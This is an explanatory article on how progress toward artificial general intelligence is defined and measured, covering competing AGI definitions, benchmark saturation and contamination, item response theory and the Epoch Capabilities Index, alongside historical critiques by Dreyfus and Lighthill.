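# Measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence against resources and elapsed time

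## What counts as progress, and what it is measured against

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Definitions differ in how much work they cover, how well a machine must do it and at what price. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies say they aim to build AGI. Judging the field's progress requires knowing how much more AI systems can do than before, and how much money, computing power, labour and time the improvement took. Measuring ability alone doesn't show how fast progress was or what resources it took.

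### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system performs one task, or a few very similar ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, lists ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. It reserves the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer.

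General-purpose AI in this sense is not yet AGI, because the term refers only to the variety of tasks a system can do, whereas AGI also requires human-level performance on all of them. A system may do many different tasks and still fail at one that any office clerk can manage. Bengio and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". In early 2026, for example, systems that answered expert science questions still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

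Observers have often mistaken success at one task for evidence of general ability. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and a few years later DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go. Andrew Ng recalled in *AGI Progress Report*, an undated letter from the early years of chatbots, that some people overestimated the technology behind both systems.

### How developers make and run a model

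Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

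In post-training, developers then refine the model by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Sometimes the reward comes from human ratings. For verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly, it can come from the check itself, such as whether code passes its tests or the answer to a sum is right. Mathematics and programming therefore provide unusually clean training signals and tests, which is a reason for caution about treating gains in those two fields as general gains.

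Running a finished model is called inference. For most of the past decade, developers improved their models mainly by using more computation in training, but more recently they have also improved them by using more during inference. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it meets a grinder, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and gave a justification for each line. A reasoning model used more computation to compare a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, and reached the better answer, the coffee bean.

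An agent is a model inside software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, and lets it plan and act over many steps. The same weights can produce quite different results depending on how long the model may reason and which tools it has, so a score means little unless the conditions are reported with it.

### Benchmarks and compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models scored over 90% on it by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. At that level, the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish them, which is called saturation. Scores can also mislead when the training data included the questions or close copies of them.

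The choice of tasks also introduces bias. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, complained that researchers evaluate AI only on neatly bounded tasks with objective answers, because those are the easiest to evaluate. If models improve fastest on these tasks, the average benchmark will overstate how much they have improved overall.

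Compute is the amount of calculation used. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

Measured efficiency depends on whether one counts only training compute or also the compute used at inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model answering in a single pass needs only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. Judged by training compute alone, the second model looks a hundred times more efficient, although some of the compute has only moved from training to inference. The European Union's AI Act also leaves out inference compute when it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10^25 training operations.

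### One gain, several rates

In its simplest form the question is a division:

rate of progress = change in ability ÷ input used

Progress can be measured against years, dollars, computing operations or researchers' time, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. For example, a hypothetical laboratory's models might score 30 on a test at the start, 40 after one year and 60 after two.

| | First year | Second year |
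|---|---|---|
| Gain in score | 10 points | 20 points |
| Spending | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Researchers | 200 | 500 |
| Points per year | 10 | 20 |
| Points per $100 million | 10 | 2 |
| Points per 100 researchers | 5 | 4 |

The laboratory's progress per year doubled in the second year, but its progress per dollar fell by four fifths and its progress per researcher fell slightly. All three calculations are correct. Progress per year is useful for predicting when a system will reach a certain score, while an investor deciding whether to put in another billion dollars should look closely at progress per dollar.

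Progress and the inputs it is divided by are both harder to measure than they look. A ten-point gain on a test can represent different amounts of improvement. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's failures, while a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of them. The inputs can also overlap. Bengio and colleagues name compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress, while *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists computing capacity, data and talent. Better algorithms come largely from talented people, who use computers for their experiments, so counting both the researchers and their algorithms as inputs counts the same effort twice.

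### Scales and doubling times

Equal distances on a linear scale represent equal additions (10, 20, 30), while on a logarithmic scale they represent equal multiplications (10, 100, 1,000). Charts of AI inputs nearly always use a logarithmic scale, because on a linear one the values from the last year or two would dwarf all earlier ones. Steady exponential growth curves ever more steeply upward on a linear chart but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one, so a reader who misses the axis labels can easily mistake very rapid growth for slow growth.

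The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is how long it takes to double. If the quantity grows by a factor of g each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 ÷ 1.609 = 0.43 years, or a little over five months. At that rate, training compute grows by a factor of 5⁵ = 3,125 in five years.

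Suppose a test score rises by 10 points whenever training compute increases tenfold. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, and the score rises by 7 points a year. A chart of scores by date shows a straight line, even though each 10-point gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. If compute growth slowed to a doubling each year, the score would rise by only 3 points a year, and no one could have predicted that slowdown from the chart alone. Real cases are more complicated because better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Analysts combine growth in compute and improvements in methods into a quantity called effective compute.

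### Seventy years of the same question

From the start, the founders of the field estimated the inputs that progress would require. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men work for two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They thought these twenty person-months might bring a significant advance on at least one of the problems they listed, which included language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. The project rested on their conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They allowed that the computers of the time might be too slow and too small, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

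In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder, made bolder forecasts, predicting that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared such predictions with results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He reported that the chess program Simon had written with two colleagues lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in a decade and had mostly gained a deeper knowledge of how hard translation is. Dreyfus saw the same pattern of quick success on easy tasks followed by diminishing returns in one area after another.

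His more lasting objection concerned the idea of progress itself. Two researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first person ever to climb a tree could claim to be on his way to the moon. The climber does get closer to the moon with every branch, and a plot of his height against time would show a steady upward trend. But he can climb no higher than the top of the tree, and he couldn't predict that limit from measurements of his height. Early success need not be a first step toward the goal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had noticed something similar in machine translation, where researchers had solved many problems quickly because those were the simple ones.

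Other researchers contested this at once. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of reviving an "old game" of curious arguments for and against AI. Dreyfus's own forecast has since proved wrong. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted, and digital computers now converse fluently in many languages, the sort of open-ended activity Dreyfus thought would need a different kind of machine. His logical point still holds, however. The systems that finally managed conversation were trained networks that owed little to the hand-written rules he had criticised, so he was arguably right about the rule-based approach.

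The objection also applies to any claim that AI is some percentage of the way to AGI. Ng described a year's work as one year of progress on what might be a "50- or 100-year journey", which would be between 1% and 2% of the distance. The accuracy of such a percentage depends on the accuracy of the guess about the total distance.

*Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) recounts that Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research with public money, worried that AI was not delivering what its advocates had promised, while the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were asking for expensive American computers. The council turned to the mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider to the field. He spent 39 days on the work, and the expenses came to £491.40, according to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020).

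Lighthill's survey of AI, published with replies from other scientists in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), concluded that no part of the field had produced the "major impact that was then promised", and that enormous sums had been spent on machine translation with very little useful result. He compared AI with what ordinary engineering had achieved over the same years, such as an automatic landing system that used classical control technology and outperformed human pilots. This comparison is demanding but fair, because a costly method deserves credit only for what it adds to a cheaper one.

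Lighthill also separated narrow results from general ones. Programs that contained much human knowledge about one specialised domain had done tolerably well, but he found the record of general-purpose programs "wholly discouraging". He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows so fast as more are added that a faster computer soon makes almost no difference.

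The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected in the same volume that much of the work Lighthill condemned was basic research into the principles of intelligent behaviour, with aims of its own. Lighthill had valued it mainly for its contributions to automation and the study of the brain. Agar gives this objection some support. He found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report at an early stage, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Judged by a different standard, the same work would have been rated more favourably. Bushell notes that funding for basic AI research in Britain nevertheless dried up quickly. Lighthill was largely right about the results of the previous 25 years, but those results reflected the methods of the time and were a poor guide to what later methods would achieve.

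### The order of work

Anyone who wants to do better than Simon or Lighthill has to take the steps in order. The first is to define AGI precisely enough to score. The second is to measure ability by combining many benchmarks into one scale and tracking how long a task AI can complete. The third is to check whether success in one domain carries over to others, which is the nearest thing to a test for Dreyfus's tree, and whether benchmark scores predict performance in paid and everyday work. The fourth is to count the money, compute, people and years, work out how much progress each unit produced, and judge a single laboratory's output against its spending. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive belong near the end because they depend on every earlier choice, and any of those choices may explain why two forecasters disagree about the year.

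## Choosing a definition of general intelligence that can be scored

Two assessors can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is an AGI, because "matches people across the full range of cognitive work" can be interpreted in different ways. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that a similar phrase, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. These choices largely determine the verdict, so an assessor should specify them in writing before looking at any scores.

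### Five choices

A definition must first specify how broad a system's abilities have to be. A system that masters 700 tasks out of 1,000 meets a definition that requires "most" tasks but not one that requires "virtually all". The choice of tasks matters as much as the share required, because a list drawn from paid occupations will contain more bookkeeping and less consoling of friends than a list drawn from everyday life.

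Which people a model is compared with can matter even more. A model that translates from Hungarian as well as the median professional translator would be at the 50th percentile of translators but above the 99th percentile of adults in general, almost none of whom can read Hungarian. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, and that humans aren't fully general themselves. This is a strong objection to using "human-level" without further detail, but it has less force against a definition that specifies a sample of people and a list of tasks.

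A definition may also set a cost limit. A model that needs $5,000 of computing to do a job that a professional does for $500 has the ability, but few employers would use it.

Most definitions leave out physical work. The earliest known use of the term, by Mark Gubrud in 1997, included it, covering "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that needs human intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among his five tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots, except for self-driving vehicles, still struggle in unstructured environments. An assessor who requires physical work is therefore largely measuring progress in robotics.

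The fifth choice is whether the system must learn on the job. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from around the time of GPT-5's release, compared the models of the day to an employee who is always in the first hour of a new job. Developers froze a model's weights after training, so it never became familiar with the place where it was used. A test of short, self-contained questions can't detect this weakness, because answering them doesn't require that familiarity.

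### Levels of performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced the "Levels of AGI" in the Google DeepMind paper *Position*. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare a system's English writing only with that of people fluent in English.

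| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

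To be rated general, a system must reach the threshold on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to what many earlier authors meant by AGI, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as its definition of AGI.

A model's rating depends on how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and reaches the 99th percentile on 30, the 50th on another 35, and less than that on the remaining 35. If "most" means more than half, the model is a Competent AGI. If it means at least 90 tasks, the same model is only an Emerging AGI, even though it performs at the Virtuoso level on 30 of them. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, and they don't specify a number. They also leave open whether a system could fail certain tasks, such as learning new skills, and still qualify.

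Systems rate higher on the scale for all-round competence than for brilliance in a few fields. The rating doesn't account for cost or for how badly a system does on the tasks it fails. A fairly narrow system could earn a high rating if the assessor filled the list with tasks of one kind, such as written exams in 100 subjects. Morris and colleagues guard against this by letting testers keep adding new tasks, and by preferring tasks that people value in real life to ones that are easy to grade.

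The comparison group is easy to get wrong. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people can, although by their own rule they should have compared it with people who can draw. Their scale also has only two levels of generality, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these depend on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters.

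### A profile of mental abilities

Another approach is to score the abilities behind the tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of data showing which test scores rise and fall together. From it they derive ten abilities, which they test with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten abilities leave out six physical or sensory abilities on a standard list, including smell and touch.

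| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
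| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models have since been superseded, but the profile shows what a single total conceals. GPT-5 scored nine out of ten on general knowledge but could store nothing new, whereas a person with that score must have a working long-term memory to have learned the material. Human tests rely on abilities occurring together, which they may not do in machines. Morris and colleagues had already warned that such tests need checking before anyone uses them on computers.

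The weights are also open to challenge. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Within those abilities, planning counts for 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, while generating images and short videos counts for 3%.

The profile measures breadth of mind, and its designers deliberately left out specialised professional skill. A system can also raise its score through what they call "capability contortions", using a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may reread an entire project file at each step, which works for a task that takes an afternoon but becomes slow and expensive for one that takes weeks. A model with unreliable recall may look everything up with a search tool.

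### What an average can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% overall with 0% for memory storage and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. An ordinary average can't distinguish it from a system that scores 90% on everything. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore replaces the average with a family of means:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

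Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for n abilities, each out of 100, and p determines how much high scores can make up for low ones. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, in which low scores dominate.

Fourati calculates an average of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the published total, but a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. His summary score, the mean of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1, is 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

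GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 is suspect because it depends on an arbitrary number. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero on one of the ten abilities makes its true geometric mean 0. Fourati gets a positive figure because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas working. A replacement 100 times larger would multiply the geometric mean by 100^(1/10), or about 1.6, and raise the 16 to 25 without any change in the model. His summary score also depends partly on this number.

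Means of this kind also change sharply after small improvements from zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 out of 100, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60 and its geometric mean from 0 to 54. Neither change describes the improvement well. It is safer to publish the whole profile, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and to print the lowest score beside any average.

### Comparing each ability with a sample of people

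*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, lists ten faculties but gives no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

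Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. These tasks should be held out, meaning that developers have never seen them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty.

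This fixes a weakness in the earlier profile, whose 100% isn't based on a measured human sample. It also shows how demanding "human-level" becomes when it applies to every ability at once. Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. Only half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty, so at least half would fail to exceed it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would succeed (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but the standard is still well above what an ordinary person could meet.

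The protocol is still a plan, and Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, added executive functions to that list and announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Until good tests exist, a system could do well on the faculties that testers can measure and fail on the others without anyone noticing. Tools can also make a test measure the wrong faculty. If a model looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

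### Economic definitions

In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". To turn this into a test, an assessor could list every mainly non-physical occupation, find professionals at the 90th percentile in each, and have clients compare their work with the AI's without knowing which was which. If the AI won in 380 of 400 occupations, it would pass a test that required "most" but fail one that required "all".

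Definitions of this kind count finished work that somebody would pay for, so they are hard to satisfy with exam technique. They miss abilities without a clear price, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, both of which Morris and colleagues mention. If the evidence has to come from actual sales or lost jobs, the measure also reflects laws, customs and slow purchasing departments. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to test whether a system could do the work, even if nobody uses it for that yet.

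Four hundred specialised programs, one for each occupation, could pass this test even though none of them could learn another job. Profit is an even weaker criterion. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within months, but an AI could do that with a lucky bet.

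### Automating AI research

The last kind of definition concerns a single industry. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones in the automation of AI research, because AI that improves AI could speed up everything else. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researcher in "research taste" (skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results). A top-human-expert-dominating AI equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly all cognitive work.

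The group tests the first two by asking what a company would prefer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) counts the automated coder as having arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

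These tests account for cost and speed automatically, because an employer would consider both. For the same reason, they let strengths make up for weaknesses, as an average does. Suppose a company's engineers, working without AI, produce software worth $100 million a year, $20 million of it from unusual problems that no AI can solve. If AI alone could produce $150 million worth of routine software a year, the company would choose the AI, and the AI would pass the test even though it couldn't solve the unusual problems.

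A system could also reach either of the first two milestones without being able to teach a class or comfort a patient. The older "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* didn't even require research taste. Only the expert-dominating AI is general by definition, and the AI Futures Project admits that its model converts research ability into general ability very roughly. No company will fire its engineers as an experiment, so outsiders have to infer what it would prefer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear how long a task an AI would have to complete to count as an automated coder.

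### One model, four verdicts

OpenAI's leading model in late 2026, a successor to GPT-5, serves as an example. The verdicts below are estimates from published evidence, and the second also depends on an assumption.

| Definition | Result | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Emerging AGI, with many tasks at higher levels | Not yet |
| Ability profile | 57% to 90% if it can't store new memories | No |
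| Better than strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | Needs a comparison in each occupation | Unproven |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Forecast, not reached | No |

The first verdict is based on *From AGI to ASI*, which in June 2026 considered current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. An assessor who required success on only a bare majority of tasks might already rate them "Competent". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who treat breadth as the key property, said in 2023 that the best language models then were AGIs.

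The range in the second row assumes that the new model has kept all of GPT-5's marks. The model would reach 90% if it had full marks for everything except memory storage. The last ten points may depend on whether saved notes count as memory. If the product saves notes on each conversation and uses them the next day, Burnell and colleagues would count that as memory because they evaluate the whole system with its built-in tools, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call it a contortion.

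A single occupation in which the model fell short would settle the third row. AI research is a candidate because it is mainly non-physical. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues did not expect SAR until 2027, which suggests that the best human researchers were still better than the model. But the economic test requires only 90th-percentile performance, which the model may have reached.

Aguilera Briones similarly tested, against several definitions, the claim that systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGIs because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based purely on performance supported the claim, but the Levels of AGI and the ability profile did not. He left the economic verdict open because he lacked evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, so another assessor might set the thresholds differently.

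### Is a bad definition worse than none?

Some critics argue against scoring general intelligence at all. They argue that a bad operational definition replaces a vague but sound idea with a precise but wrong one, which people then work toward. If researchers had defined intelligence as skill at Go, for example, they would have declared success with AlphaGo. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes popular definitions of AGI as inconsistent, infeasible or impossible to assess. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

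The objection is right about any definition that treats passing a test as proof of general intelligence. But people will keep claiming or denying that AGI has arrived whether or not anyone defines it, and nobody can check a claim that rests on a private definition. People could easily see that Go was too narrow a test because its criteria for success were public. A flawed test can also help rule out AGI. Morris and colleagues note that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level.

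A good milestone is clear enough for two graders to reach the same answer, and it marks a change that matters outside the test. It measures the ability itself, because a substitute that works for people can fail for machines. A human who passes the bar exam can usually learn to practise law, but GPT-4 could pass it without the reliability or memory the job requires. A good milestone also excludes flukes. In 1984 a program called Racter was credited as the author of a published book, mostly because readers were curious about a book by a computer. A graded scale is better than a single pass mark because it shows partial progress.

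It also matters who judges whether a definition has been met. Aguilera Briones argues that a company's financial interest in the verdict makes its definition less suitable as a public standard, but doesn't make it false. The companies that reportedly chose $100 billion in profit as a threshold also keep the accounts that would show whether they had reached it.

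## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Tracking progress over several years requires a measure that works at both ends of the period. Single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI. The institute built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine many short-lived benchmarks into one longer-lasting scale.

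### Why a single benchmark fails

Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems in four tiers, saturated quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the company's September model. A chart of these scores would be nearly flat before 2026 and flat again from now on, however fast models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, removed the science test GPQA Diamond from its index in September because the test had saturated.

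Contamination is another problem, because a model trained on a benchmark's questions may recall an answer instead of working it out. One defence is to keep questions private, and Artificial Analysis gave such tests more weight in its September update. Another is to write new questions, as OpenAI did after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months.

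Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar check with the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old and much discussed online. Epoch AI's researchers also had models play the sequel, released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the comparison can't measure how much prior knowledge helped, but the model clearly didn't depend on it entirely.

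Scores also depend on elicitation, or how well testers prompt and equip a model to show what it can do. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter for its provider, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). If testers improve their software every year, some of the progress on a chart comes from the software rather than the models.

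Combining benchmarks solves the problem of saturation. It only dilutes contamination and poor elicitation, because an index inherits whatever errors its component scores contain.

### Separating ability from difficulty

A score of 50% may come from a weak model on an easy test or a strong model on a hard one. Examiners and psychologists long ago addressed this problem with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together. *AI Measurement Science*, the programme of a Stanford laboratory, proposes to base AI evaluation on the same methods.

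The usual version starts from the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but the logarithm of the odds can take any value, so it can rise in a straight line with ability:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Solving for p gives

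p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model three units above it succeeds 95% of the time. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time.

The formula also explains why saturated tests reveal little about ability. A contributor to the discussion of *A benchmark is a sensor* points to the item information curve, which plots how precisely a question measures ability at each level. In this statistical model, the information is a²p(1 − p). With a = 1, it is 0.25 when the AI model succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time. About 25 of the easy questions would therefore provide as much information as one well-matched question.

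Suppose that an old model, A, took only an easy test, a new model, C, took only a hard one, and a third model, B, took both. For simplicity, assume that all questions on a test are equally difficult and that a is 1 on both tests.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | Not taken |
| Model B | 95% | 12% |
| Model C | Not taken | 50% |

If the easy test has difficulty 0, A's score of 73% means an ability of 1, and B's 95% means an ability of 3. B's 12% on the hard test corresponds to log odds of −2, so that test has difficulty 5. C scored 50% on it, so C's ability is also 5, four units above A's. The formula predicts that C would score 99% on the easy test and A 2% on the hard one.

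The weak point is the assumption about a. If the hard test's a were 0.5, B's score of 12% would put the test's difficulty at 7, and C would be six units above A instead of four. One linking model's scores aren't enough to determine which value of a is right, so analysts need scores from many models on both tests, preferably well away from 0% and 100%.

### How the index works

ECI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

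score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's overall difficulty and α_b its slope. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. At one stage Epoch AI had 1,123 scores, from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Its later overview by Epoch AI counts 41 benchmarks.

In Epoch AI's published data, GPT-4 links two mathematics tests because it has scores on both. It got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Of these two tests, Meta's Llama 2-70B has a score only on GSM8K (70%), and GPT-5 has one only on OTIS Mock AIME (87%). The index placed Llama 2-70B at 117, GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 alone would be a poor link, since both of its scores are near the ends of the range, where they carry little information. The index depends on dozens of other overlaps.

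The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a score of 100 doesn't mean human level.

Epoch AI says in its FAQ on the index that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the same gain can raise scores on a particular test by very different amounts. Claude 2 and a GPT-4o model from August 2024 were nine points apart on the index and scored 3% and 6% on OTIS Mock AIME. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 were also nine or ten points apart, but they scored 31% and 84% because the test's difficulty lay between their abilities.

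A point also doesn't represent a fixed amount of economic value. The equal spacing of points depends on the assumption that scores follow this S-shaped curve. With another curve, parts of the scale would stretch or shrink, and a steady trend might look like a changing one.

### Eight points a year, then fifteen

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 (90% confidence interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18). The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

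Only 17 models set records, so the bend could plausibly be due to chance. Two lines always fit better than one, so the researchers compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. When they resampled the records 2,000 times, two lines beat one on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. This is good evidence of a faster pace, though not proof. The researchers didn't test a smoothly accelerating curve.

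In a second analysis, using data accessed on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that among record-setting models, reasoning models advanced by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6.

Different start dates probably explain much of the difference between 8 and 6. The earlier analysis, which gave 8, began in 2021 and so included the fast rise up to GPT-4. The line that gives 6 starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, just before an unusually flat stretch. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

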